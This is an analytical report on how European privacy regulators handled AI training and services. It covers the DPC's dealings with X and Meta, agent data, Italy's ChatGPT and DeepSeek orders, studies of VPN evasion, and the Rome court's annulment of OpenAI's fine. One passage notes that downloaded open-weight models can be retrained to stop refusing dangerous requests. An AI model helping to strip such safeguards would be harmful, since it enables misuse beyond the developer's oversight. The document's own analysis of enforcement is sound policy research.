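The undertaking covers about twelve weeks of posts. Reuters' *X agrees to not use some EU user data* explains that these dates were chosen because X had collected the posts before users could opt out. The undertaking did not prevent X from training on posts from other parts of the world, or on later posts by Europeans who had not opted out.

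Some reports made the outcome sound much bigger. Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan* reported a permanent end to training on the public posts of X's 60 million EU users. It also reported criticism from the privacy group noyb that the DPC had not pursued the core violations. noyb had filed its own complaints with nine other authorities to get the legal questions answered.

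*DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry, also overstates the result, describing it as an interim injunction that the DPC obtained in September 2024. X's counsel told the judge that the case could end with no further order, and the DPC agreed. The High Court therefore never had to decide how wide an order section 134 allows.

Even so, going to court helped the DPC. X had refused its requests, but gave way and made a promise to the court in the same week that the DPC applied. The GDPR's ordinary procedure for lead authorities would probably have taken months. The promise also covered users throughout the EU and EEA, whereas the Garante's order against ChatGPT covered only people in Italy. However, X had already been processing the posts for 93 days when it made the promise.

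### Whether X deleted or retrained a model

X's counsel said on 4 September that the company had already deleted the posts from the twelve weeks. The undertaking required X to delete this data and not process it again. It did not require X to delete or retrain any version of Grok, and nobody has reported that X did.

During training, a program slightly adjusts the model's weights after each batch of text so that the model predicts such text better. The trained model then runs without the text. Deleting the files therefore prevents the developer from using them again but leaves the weights unchanged. The only sure way to remove the influence of the posts is to retrain the model without them, which can be very expensive for a large model.

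X had probably used some of the posts to train a model by August. In its statement on the outcome, the Data Protection Commission (2024) quoted the judge at the first hearing, who understood from a letter in the case that X was using the data to train "the Grok 1 I think it is". She was unsure of the version, and X has not published an account of which models it trained on the posts.

The DPC might have settled for the data because European authorities did not yet agree on whether a trained model contains personal data. If it had demanded the deletion of Grok, it would have had to win that argument in court against a company that was ready to fight. The day the case ended, the DPC asked the EDPB for its opinion on the question, and it received the opinion three months later.

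In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to develop the Grok models. The DPC had last fined the company in 2020, according to Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data*. That fine was €450,000 for reporting a data breach late.

According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), X has since answered several rounds of questions, and the DPC was still gathering information at the end of 2025. Legal 500's *DPC AI Insights Report* (2026), an article on a legal directory's website, notes that in September 2026 the DPC still had inquiries open into two technology companies over data associated with their AI models. It doesn't name the companies, but X is presumably one of them. If so, more than two years after X began using the posts, no regulator had decided whether it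 was allowed to. A regulator could in principle still order X to delete a model, but by then the Grok models of 2024 would be old, and X would lose little by deleting them.

### Meta's pause

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave way more easily than X and at an earlier stage. In May 2024 it announced plans to train its language model on its users' personal data. The DPC found that users struggled to understand Meta's notices and had trouble finding and completing the objection form, according to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026). The DPC also had doubts about Meta's claim that its legitimate interests justified the training. It asked Meta to pause the plan voluntarily, and Meta agreed in June.

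Meta returned in February 2025 with a revised risk assessment and a new justification. It had added filters and measures to remove identifying details from the data, and it planned to inform users over a longer period. The DPC concluded that it had no grounds for further action at that time, and Meta went ahead with the training that year. The DPC was still in contact with Meta about the training when it wrote its 2025 annual report, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*.

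The pause delayed Meta's use of one source of training data by at least eight months and changed how Meta handled it. It protected people whose posts were at stake better than the action against X did. Meta had only proposed to use the data, so no model had been trained on it, while X had been using its data for three months. Deleting data protects people most if the developer has not yet trained on it.

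The DPC has restricted other data in the same way. One company wanted to train on every public post, comment and article since its platform began, and argued that training was part of the original purpose of collecting them. The DPC thought that people who posted before 2014 could not reasonably have expected this. It recommended leaving the older material out, and the company did. In another case, in January 2025, DPC staff checked a live chatbot and found that non-subscribers using it on a phone had no way to opt out of training. The fault may have affected about 7.7 million people in the EEA. The company fixed it by February and promised not to train on the data it had collected in the meantime.

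### AI agents and other people's messages

In the autumn of 2026 the DPC turned to data from AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as sorting email or booking a trip. An agent has to read the material it works on, and much of it concerns people who have never dealt with the company behind the agent. Someone who sends holiday photos to a friend may not know that the friend has connected an agent to the account that receives them.

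X began collecting such third-party data through its agent, Grok Bot, in late October to train its models. Dale Sunderland, one of the DPC's commissioners, told Politico that the regulator had asked X to suspend this and that X had confirmed doing so. UA.News summarised the interview in *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*. The headline is too strong, because the DPC made a request, not an order, and the request covered one kind of data. Sunderland was concerned about what companies later do with the data that agents gather, and did not object to AI agents as such.

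The suspension had taken effect by 17 November, the date of EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). That is at most about three weeks after the collection began, compared with 93 days in 2024, and this time the DPC did not need a court. X had reasons to be more careful, having already been through one High Court case and faced two new DPC inquiries since. The second inquiry, opened in February 2026, concerns sexualised fake images that Grok had made of real people (Chan, 2026, *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*). X did not respond to Politico's request for comment, so its actual reasons are unknown.

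X also has not disclosed whether it trained a model on the data from those weeks, or whether it deleted the data. Sunderland said the DPC would keep talking to the company to find out what had happened and decide what to do next.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) was also discussing similar plans with a second, unnamed company. On 4 December, it announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several global technology companies had committed, after talks with the DPC, not to train their models on private communications. The companies had planned to use data that agents and similar tools extracted from private message services. Several also made commitments about special category data, the GDPR's term for sensitive information such as health records, though the DPC was still discussing that subject.

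The DPC's position seems to have hardened during the autumn. In September it wrote of a "very high threshold" for training on private messages, according to A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). By December it said outright that such training does not comply with the GDPR.

This is probably the DPC's most far-reaching intervention in AI training, because it involves several companies and a kind of data that agents could collect in enormous quantities. It is also the hardest to verify, because the DPC did not name the companies or publish their commitments. X made its 2024 promise to a judge, but these companies made theirs to the DPC, so breaking them would not be contempt of court. The DPC would have to open an inquiry or apply under section 134 before anyone could force a company to stop. The DPC says it will work to ensure the companies keep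 their commitments and will take further action if necessary.

### What a developer gives up

None of these companies has disclosed how much the loss of data hindered its models. The effect depends on how easily a developer can replace the data. X gave up twelve weeks of posts from one region and kept the rest of its archive. Meta lost its European users' posts for longer, but the DPC had not asked it to stop training on other text. A developer can also license text from publishers or have one model write training examples for another.

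Private messages may be harder to replace. They show how people arrange meetings, settle disputes and change their minds, which would be useful for training an agent to act on someone's behalf. Public web pages contain much less of this. A company that keeps its promise to the DPC might therefore have a somewhat worse agent than a competitor elsewhere that trains on its customers' inboxes. No published test has measured the difference.

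To keep a model from gaining a dangerous ability, a regulator would have to remove the data the model learns that ability from. Ireland's Data Protection Commission instead decides which data to restrict based on whose it is, whether those people knew about the training, and whether they could refuse. Its interventions could succeed in protecting privacy and still leave a developer with a model that is just as capable but knows less about individual Europeans.

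### How often the DPC delays a launch

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) is a better guide to what usually happens than the famous cases of X and Meta. It covers the Commission's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, including its dealings with Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X.

Supervision is separate from the DPC's formal inquiries and mostly voluntary. A company describes a product before launching it in the EU, and the DPC asks questions, reads the company's risk assessments, and may make non-binding recommendations. It never certifies that a product is lawful. The DPC wants at least eight weeks for this process, but many companies approach it much closer to the launch. In 2025 the DPC itself started 57% of its 498 supervision contacts with multinational technology companies, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data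 Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, though not all of those contacts were about AI.

William Fry gives the main figures from the September report:

- The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in the five years. Of these, 143 involved generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.
- Of the AI products that launched in the EU in 2024 and 2025 after supervision, 59% received recommendations. The median number was three, and one product received 18.
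- Across all five years, 95% launched without a delay attributable to the DPC.
- Nine launches were late or never happened after the DPC intervened: one in 2022, one in 2023, four in 2024 and three in 2025.

The DPC concludes that companies do best to come to it early. On this view, the small number of delays is a sign of success, because the DPC deals with problems while a product is still easy to change. The agreements on private messages and on posts from before 2014 support this view, since in both cases companies changed what they would train on without a formal order. The 95% would include a product that a company had substantially redesigned on the DPC's advice, as long as it came out on time, but not a plan that a company dropped before mentioning it to the DPC.

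A less favourable reading is that the DPC has the power to stop companies but hardly ever uses it. It delayed or prevented about one launch in twenty, and it went to court over AI training once in five years. Of its recommendations, 72% mentioned transparency, meaning what companies tell people about the use of their data. Better notices are worth having, but they seldom change what a model can do.

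The yearly figures also partly support the sceptics. The DPC began counting generative AI products separately in 2023, and recorded 25 that year and 82 in 2025, which leaves 36 for 2024. Between 2024 and 2025 the number of generative products more than doubled, while the number of delayed or cancelled launches fell from four to three. Companies may have learned what the DPC would object to, or the DPC may have been spreading its staff more thinly, but the totals are too small to tell. Some of the delayed products may also not have been generative.

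All these figures come from the DPC itself, which decided what counted as an AI product and which delays to attribute to itself. It has reason to want the public to see it as effective and companies to see it as easy to work with. The figure of nine combines delays with cancellations, so a product released a week late counts the same as one never released. The 180 products include age checks, facial recognition and content recommendation systems, so few of them provide much evidence about frontier models.

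Someone worried about a dangerous model would instead want to know how often a company stops when the DPC asks it to. In the public cases, the companies eventually stopped using at least some of the data, although X did so in 2024 only once it was in court. That is a good record, but the DPC publicises its successes, and several of the known cases come from its own report and press statements. If a company declined a request and the DPC let the matter drop, the public would probably never hear about it.

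## How far a national ban reaches

The Garante's 2023 order against ChatGPT took effect because OpenAI agreed to block visitors from Italy. A national order can fall short if users get round the block by appearing to be in another country, or if the company refuses to block anyone. It can also fall short if the developer has released the model's weights, because people can then run their own copies without the developer's help. These gaps have different causes, so closing one may leave the others open.

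### Users who got round the Italian block

OpenAI blocked users in Italy by their IP addresses, so they could get around the block with a VPN as long as ChatGPT was running in another country.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied how Italians reacted in the first days of the block. It used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which publicly records the time of every change to an open project. The sample had 8,193 users, 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. The study compared the change in the Italians' activity after the ban with the change in the other two countries, to cancel out anything that affected all three equally.

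"The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology", a 2023 paper on Italy's ChatGPT ban, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days, 3 and 4 April 2023, and then recovered. The measure that fell was the chance that a user published a release, meaning a finished version of a program for others to install. About 2.4% of users did so on a given day, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their GitHub profile. The sample had roughly 960 such Italians, so the 50% amounts to about two dozen missing releases over the two days. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and on 5, 6 and 11 April the difference in releases was too small to distinguish from chance.

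Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that Italians had probably lost two days finding a way back to ChatGPT. To test this, they used daily data on Google searches for VPNs in 25 EU countries and a technique called synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened in Italy without the ban. It combines the other countries' figures into an artificial Italy whose searches match the real one's before the ban. Any gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect of the ban.

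On 3 April, searches for VPNs in the real Italy were 52.2 percentage points higher than in the artificial one. The gap shrank over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points over the whole working week. These points are on Google's index of search interest, which Google scales separately for each country, so they do not measure the share of Italians who looked for a VPN.

The researchers also counted users of Tor, a free network that hides a person's address by passing traffic through a chain of other computers. Tor publishes a list of its ordinary entry points, called relays, so a firewall between the user and Tor can easily block them. It also has unlisted entry points, called bridges, which are harder to identify. The number of Italians using ordinary relays barely changed, while the number using bridges rose by roughly 10% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute this to people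 trying to lower the risk of ChatGPT refusing them. This is doubtful because a bridge only changes where traffic enters Tor, and a website receives only the address of the computer where it leaves. Few people use Tor, so a 10% rise may also represent a small number of users.

These figures are good evidence that some Italians tried to get round the block, but only weak evidence of how many succeeded. Someone who searches for VPNs may never install one, and some people will have searched out of curiosity after reading about VPNs in the news. When searches fell after 3 April, people may have found what they needed or given up. The reported 400% rise in VPN downloads does not show what people then did with the VPN. The best evidence would be OpenAI's own records, which could show accounts that had always connected from Italy suddenly connecting from abroad.

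### What programmers' output shows about evasion

People's behaviour is also evidence of how well the block worked. If everyone had got round the ban on ChatGPT within an hour, their work should hardly have changed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their 2023 study with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), in which they no longer found a fall in overall output. They used more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared the four working days from 3 April with the same days the week before. Users whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, whom they treated as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the two working days after the ban, and other programmers accepted more of their proposed changes. More experienced users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks in a project). Kreitmeir and Raschky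 suggest that ChatGPT's coding mistakes may have been slowing down people who could not spot them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period and found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended, and counted new projects, changes to code and proposed changes to other people's code. In the first week of the ban, Italian output was 8.7% lower than it would otherwise have been. Over all four weeks it was 6.4% lower, and it returned to normal when ChatGPT came back. Output fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, while the other groups showed no clear change.

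The two papers use different comparison countries, measures of output and definitions of an inexperienced user, but the most important difference is probably the period they cover. One covers only four days, just before Easter, which is a short time in which to judge a programmer's work. Bonabi and colleagues' estimate is better evidence on the ban as a whole, although it too covers only work on public projects.

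Neither paper measured how many people got round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not obtain daily figures on VPN use, and Bonabi and colleagues could not tell which programmers used one. Evasion also distorts the results, because a programmer who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN counts as someone who lost it. For people who used ChatGPT before the ban, the relationship is roughly:

measured fall in output = share who really lost access × fall among those who lost it

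If nobody got round the ban, a measured 8.7% fall in output means that ChatGPT users lost 8.7% on average. If half of them got round it, those who lost access lost 17.4% on average. We cannot tell from the data which case applies. If the sample included programmers who had never used ChatGPT, the measured fall would understate the loss even further.

Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by looking at the first week alone, when they expected few people to have set up a VPN yet. Output fell slightly more in that week than over the full four, which fits the idea that more people got round the ban as it went on. Their week-by-week estimates fit it less well. Output was down about 8% in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. If VPN use had risen steadily, output should not have dropped again in the fourth week. The weekly figures are noisy, though,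 and only the first week's is clearly different from zero.

The block probably affected some programmers for several weeks, even though most of them could presumably have installed a VPN in minutes. One reason may be that, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their own devices and networks, so evasion may have happened mostly on private computers at home. A company that wanted to keep its staff off ChatGPT could rely on the block, though a determined employee could still use a phone.

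Italians could also use OpenAI's technology without evading the ban, because GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, ran on it and stayed available in Italy throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible too, but Bonabi and colleagues write that Bard arrived in Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. If Bonabi and colleagues are right, an Italian who lost ChatGPT in April 2023 had few alternatives. Today there are many more chatbots, and an order against one would push its users towards the others.

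### DeepSeek and the Italian order

The Italian data on VPNs come from a case in which the company cooperated. The main example of a company that disputed the regulator's authority is China's DeepSeek, whose chatbot millions of people downloaded within days of its worldwide launch.

On 28 January 2025, the Garante announced in a press release, *IA* (2025), that it had sent questions to the two companies behind the service, Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek. It asked what personal data they collected, from where, for what purposes and on what legal ground, and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to answer, according to Security Affairs' *Italy’s data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*.

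DeepSeek's companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), its order of 30 January, reports that its staff found the app gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores but the website still working. The site warned of limits on new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks", but existing users could log in as normal.

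The Garante rejected the companies' argument that the GDPR did not apply to them. People in Italy were using the service, so DeepSeek was offering it to people in the EU, which Article 3 covers. The Garante found that the companies had failed to cooperate and had no representative in the EU, and that their privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal ground for each use of data. It also treated the storage of Italians' data in China as a breach of the duty to keep data secure.

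The Garante ordered a definitive limitation on DeepSeek's processing of the data of people in Italy, effective as soon as the companies received the order. Its 2023 order against ChatGPT had been temporary, and it soon set conditions for lifting it. The DeepSeek order has no end date and names no conditions for a return, though the Garante opened an investigation at the same time and reserved the right to decide otherwise when it finished. In both cases, it threatened a fine and criminal punishment if the companies disobeyed.

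When the Garante issued its order against DeepSeek, the company had already withdrawn its app in response to the regulator's questions, but its website was still running. *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante's press release on the order, said in its headline that the regulator had blocked DeepSeek. DeepSeek's reply to the questions suggests it hoped that withdrawing the app would put it outside the Garante's reach. The order went further than the withdrawal by covering the website and existing users, but it is not known whether DeepSeek ever shut those users out.

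DeepSeek had much less reason to comply than OpenAI. OpenAI was setting up an Irish subsidiary and wanted to sell across Europe. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU and said it did not want the Italian market. A fine would have been hard to collect, and its executives were in China. It gave up the app, which was a small loss, but did not accept that it had to give up anything else.

DeepSeek was more cooperative with South Korea's privacy regulator. In February 2025 it suspended new downloads of its app there while the regulator examined how the company handled data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, so the suspension covered even less than the Garante's order. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy terms.

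### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection authority asked DeepSeek to either remove its apps from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal requirements for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), and Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Told DeepSeek App Is Illegal in Germany* (2025) reports that it ignored the request altogether.

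According to The Edge Singapore (2025), the commissioner, Meike Kamp, could have fined the company but decided against it because she would not be able to enforce the penalty in China. On 27 June she instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone report content they believe to be illegal to the service hosting it, which must then review the report and decide what to do.

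App stores are attractive places to enforce a ban. Apple and Google control most of the supply of phone apps, run their European stores through companies inside the EU, and have a lot of other business there to lose. An authority that cannot compel a developer in China may be able to compel Apple or Google, which can remove an app without the developer's cooperation.

But an Article 16 notice only obliges the store to consider the matter. In August the app was still available in Germany. Google had said "We don't intend to remove the app", and Apple had not replied, according to Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025). Pulse-Z is a small outlet, so its account deserves some caution. A heading in the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, still describes the case as a block the Commissioner had requested. Neither store is known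 to have removed the app in Germany since.

The law professor Theodore Christakis argued that Berlin had used the wrong tool. As Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his article, a notice leaves Apple and Google to settle a complicated privacy dispute that a public authority should decide. The stores could also treat the same app as illegal in one country and acceptable in another. Article 9 of the same act provides for binding orders, which the recipient can challenge in court. Christakis would keep these orders as a last resort against companies that have no base in the EU and refuse to cooperate, and use the GDPR's own powers against everyone else.

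He also doubted Berlin's legal argument. Kamp relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data out of the EU, which require equivalent protection for the data abroad. But under the EDPB's guidelines, data that a foreign company collects directly from users, as a chatbot does, is not a transfer. The Garante had objected to the same storage in China under the GDPR's security rule. Google would therefore have had to remove a popular app based on a contested reading of the law, without an order to cite if DeepSeek complained.

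Google's refusal supports Christakis's criticism of the notice, but it does not show that app stores would defy a binding order, because Berlin did not try one. Apple and Google have much the same reasons to obey European law as OpenAI had in 2023, and DeepSeek's absence from Europe would not protect them from fines.

A successful order to an app store stops people from installing the app in the usual way, but it does not close the website, as Italy found. People who already have the app generally keep it. Businesses that build a model into their own software connect directly to the developer's servers without using an app store. To cut off all these routes, a regulator would also have to deal with internet providers and perhaps with the companies that host the model, and a user with a VPN could still get around the providers' blocks.

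### Models that anyone can download

D'Ottavio describes DeepSeek's model as open source, and according to datenschutz notizen, anyone may freely use and modify the model and its code. Many people outside the company therefore have copies of the weights, which an order to an app store cannot remove.

DeepSeek's website sends what users type to the company's servers, where the model runs. DeepSeek can cut off access by turning off the servers or refusing connections. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer or a rented one. This copy needs no connection to DeepSeek and would keep working if the company closed. DeepSeek can't turn off such copies and may not know who has them.

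An order can require DeepSeek to stop offering the files, but it cannot make DeepSeek retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Those people can share the files, modify them and publish the result under another name. A website that hosts models could take down its own copies, but not the ones on people's machines.

The Garante's order is addressed to the two DeepSeek companies and covers only processing "in the context of the DeepSeek service", so it does not apply to downloaded copies of the model. An Italian firm that ran the model on its own servers would be responsible for its own processing, and the Garante would need a separate order against it. Issuing separate orders is feasible for a few large companies but much harder for thousands of small ones, and hobbyists' use at home is probably exempt from data protection law.

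The order doesn't reach downloaded copies of the model, but this may hardly matter for the Garante's purposes. One of its main complaints was that Italians' conversations ended up in China. Someone who runs the model on their own laptop sends nothing to China, so the downloaded copy is safer for their privacy than the official app. The model may still have learned personal data during training, and a firm using it could mishandle its customers' data, but the most serious part of the problem that led to the order is gone.

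For someone worried about what the model can help people do, a downloaded copy is a bigger problem than the one on DeepSeek's servers. It has the same abilities, but the developer can no longer see how people use it, suspend an account or add a filter. Users can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The largest models need expensive machines, which limits who can run them, but a company or a well-funded group can rent the machines.

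A regulator can stop an open-weight model effectively only before the developer releases it. After release, an order can still slow the model's spread and keep the developer from publishing an improved version. It can also keep law-abiding companies from using the model, which would cut its use considerably. But it cannot take the model away from people willing to ignore the law.

### When a leaky ban is good enough

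When some people evade a ban, how much good it does depends on how the harm is spread among users.

Suppose a regulator blocks a chatbot in one country and 15% of its users there get round the block. The 15% is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure for Italy. If the harm is that the chatbot misuses each user's personal data, and each user suffers about equally, the block still prevents 85% of the harm.

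Now suppose that ten of the million want the chatbot's help with a serious attack. If they are no better at evading the block than anyone else, each has a 15% chance of getting through. Assuming they act independently, the chance that the block stops all ten is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so there is about an 80% chance that at least one gets through. The table gives the same calculation for other leak rates.

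| Share of users who get round the block | People still using the chatbot | Privacy harm prevented | Chance that at least one of the ten gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300,000 | 70% | 97% |
| 15% | 150,000 | 85% | 80% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 95% | 40% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 99% | 10% |

The last column is probably too optimistic, because people planning an attack have a strong reason to get through and are likely to be more careful and patient than average users. If all ten know how to use a VPN, all ten get through whichever row applies, and the block prevents none of the harm, even if the overall leak rate falls to 1%.

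A national ban that can be bypassed with a VPN will rarely stop someone patient enough to plan a serious cyberattack. Installing a VPN takes a few minutes and is far easier than carrying out the attack, and online guides explained how to do it during the Italian ban. The ban may still stop or delay some dangerous users. People who need a chatbot's help to do harm may be less capable than those who do not, and some may act on impulse and give up at the first obstacle.

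Someone who reaches a hosted service through a VPN is still using the developer's servers. The developer can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close the account, just as it can for users in countries without a ban. It could also tighten the block, for instance by checking the country of a user's payment card, which a VPN does not change. The developer can do none of this once someone has downloaded the model, so a leak of the weights is much more serious than VPN access, even if the same number of people gain access.

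A regulator should consider who gets around a block as well as how many people do. The GitHub studies suggest that some programmers, who are more technically skilled than the general public, lost access to ChatGPT for a while. But those programmers mostly wanted to get on with their work, and many had employers who would have objected to a VPN. The studies are therefore poor evidence of how well the block would have stopped people with something to hide and no employer watching.

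## Whether orders survive a change of regulator and the courts

A ban can also fail even if no user gets round it, because the order behind it may stop binding the company. An order is durable if it still binds the company after the company has reorganised, appealed or waited. The Garante suspended its ban on ChatGPT within weeks, so the ban's durability was never tested, but the fine that followed was tested and did not remain binding.

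### The €15 million decision

The Garante adopted decision no. 755 on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. The decision alleged that OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 leak, had not shown that it chose a legal ground before it began training, had an inadequate privacy policy and lacked age checks. It also alleged that OpenAI had not run the information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023 as the ninth condition for ChatGPT's return.

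The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan and 45 days from the Garante's approval to start the campaign. The subtitle of a law journal report, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025), left open whether this was the last episode in the case.

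OpenAI appealed the Garante's decision to Rome's court of first instance on ten grounds, and the filing automatically suspended the information campaign the Garante had ordered. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI obtain a guarantee from a bank or insurer, payable on demand, for the full €15 million. OpenAI lodged the guarantee on 22 May. On 18 March 2026 a single judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the whole decision and declared the guarantee void. She relied entirely on OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

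The court's full reasons became public on 28 May, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Until then, commentators could only guess whether the court had objected to the size of the fine, the findings or something else.

### How the case should have moved to Ireland

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it had no establishment in the EU, so every national authority could act against it. That changed while the Garante was investigating. The court reasoned as follows:

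1. The GDPR gives the lead authority charge of a company's cross-border processing, but does not say what happens if the company acquires its first EU establishment halfway through a case.
2. The EDPB had addressed this in its Opinion 8/2019, which the French and Swedish authorities had requested. If a company from outside the European Economic Area sets up a main or only establishment there during a proceeding, the proceeding passes to the authority of that country.
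3. The case can move until an authority adopts a final decision. After that, a change in the company's structure has no effect on who is competent.
4. On 15 February 2024 the DPC notified OpenAI that it recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment. The Garante adopted its final decision almost nine months later.
5. The Garante should therefore have handed the case to the DPC in February, and had no power to issue the decision in November.

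The opinion is soft law, which does not bind as legislation does, but the judge treated it as an authoritative guide to a question that the GDPR leaves open. The Board had chosen the final decision as the cut-off because it is an objective date. It also wanted the authority that decides a case to be able to enforce the result, and to reduce the risk that two authorities, or none, would consider themselves in charge.

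The date of recognition matters because OpenAI Ireland had existed as a company since 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's ban. A later PPC Land article explains that incorporation alone does not create an establishment under the GDPR, which requires real activity through stable arrangements. The court used the recognition date and accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its formal proceedings 20 days earlier, on 26 January 2024.

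On that reckoning, the Garante had 322 days from its ban to reach a final decision before it lost the case. It took 583.

### The arguments the court rejected

The Garante had tried to divide the case, knowing that the DPC had become the lead authority. It sent Ireland the papers on breaches it considered still continuing and kept the part of the case about breaches it considered complete before 15 February 2024, such as the failure to report the leak within 72 hours. It argued that the opinion moved only cases about continuing breaches, citing a paragraph that describes the questions as "mainly" concerning such breaches.

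The judge drew the opposite conclusion from the same word, reasoning that an opinion that mainly concerns continuing breaches does not concern them exclusively. She thought the Board had mentioned them because a long breach is more likely than a short one to overlap with a company's move.

She also raised the practical objection that it is often unclear whether a breach has ended, so the Garante's test would make competence uncertain. A court would have to examine the breach before deciding whether the authority had been entitled to examine it. One case could also be split between two authorities, as this one was.

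The Garante's other main argument was that the law in force at the time of the breach should decide who may punish it. The judge replied that the law had not changed, since the GDPR applied throughout. A fact about OpenAI had changed, and the opinion set out the consequences. She noted that other authorities investigating OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland after the recognition.

Theodore Christakis, the law professor who had criticised Berlin's notice to the app stores, and the lawyer Giulio Monga find this unconvincing. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), they argue that who can act on a breach should depend on whether it is over. A lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no such establishment when the earliest breaches took place. The court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could punish what OpenAI had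 done before February 2024, and if Ireland cannot, no other authority can.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) takes the more common view that the file "merely changes hands". The opinion supports this view because it provides for pending cases to continue before the new lead authority. But an opinion cannot give the DPC a power that the GDPR does not grant, and Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide the question.

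The possible gap matters more for punishing a company than for stopping its service, because a halt concerns what the company is doing now, and the DPC's power over OpenAI's current processing is not in doubt. Losing the fine still weakens future orders. One of the five charges was that OpenAI had disobeyed the Garante's order to run a campaign, and the penalty for that was lost with the rest of the fine. A company that expects to change regulator before a fine becomes final has less to fear from ignoring a condition.

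### A file without a verdict

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. The judge examined one ground of appeal and did not examine the other nine, which included OpenAI's arguments about its training data, its privacy policy and the size of the fine. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called the fine excessive and far above its Italian revenue at the time. The judge ordered each side to bear its own costs because the question was new.

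Christakis had doubted the size of the fine, which was not far below the €20 million penalty imposed on Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance. But he considered the findings against OpenAI hard to dispute. He gave these views in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the ruling, before the reasons were available.

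In early June 2026 the Garante was still able to appeal to the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's supreme court, but no appeal has become public. The Garante has replaced the decision on its website with a notice that it has "temporarily" removed the text because of the judgment. It is unclear whether it hopes to restore the text.

Little is known about what the DPC has done with the papers it received from Italy. It has not announced an inquiry into OpenAI, although it says it announced one into X over Grok's sexualised images within weeks of the first media reports. OpenAI could be one of the two unnamed companies under investigation over their AI models in September 2026, but nothing published identifies it.

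One record of the DPC's work on OpenAI concerns a complaint made to the Dutch authority on 4 October 2023. The Dutch authority passed it to Dublin on 2 April 2024, about seven weeks after the recognition. In a document dated 9 May 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) dealt with the complaint under the EDPB's guidelines on amicable settlements. Such a settlement can resolve one person's grievance, but it is not a ruling on how OpenAI trained its models.

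Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also began investigating ChatGPT in 2023. Shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of one authority told Christakis that its own decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear very soon. By March 2026, none had published a final decision on the launch period.

### What an emergency order can still do

The Rome judgment did not annul the 2023 ban. OpenAI had appealed only against decision no. 755, and the Garante had let ChatGPT return long before. The court's reasoning also gives no reason to think the ban was unlawful, because the DPC had not yet recognised an OpenAI establishment when the Garante imposed it.

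OpenAI now has a lead authority, so the Garante could not simply repeat what it did. If ChatGPT leaked users' conversations again, the Garante could still order a stop in Italy under the urgency procedure, which the judge listed among the exceptions to the lead authority's control. The order would last three months at most.

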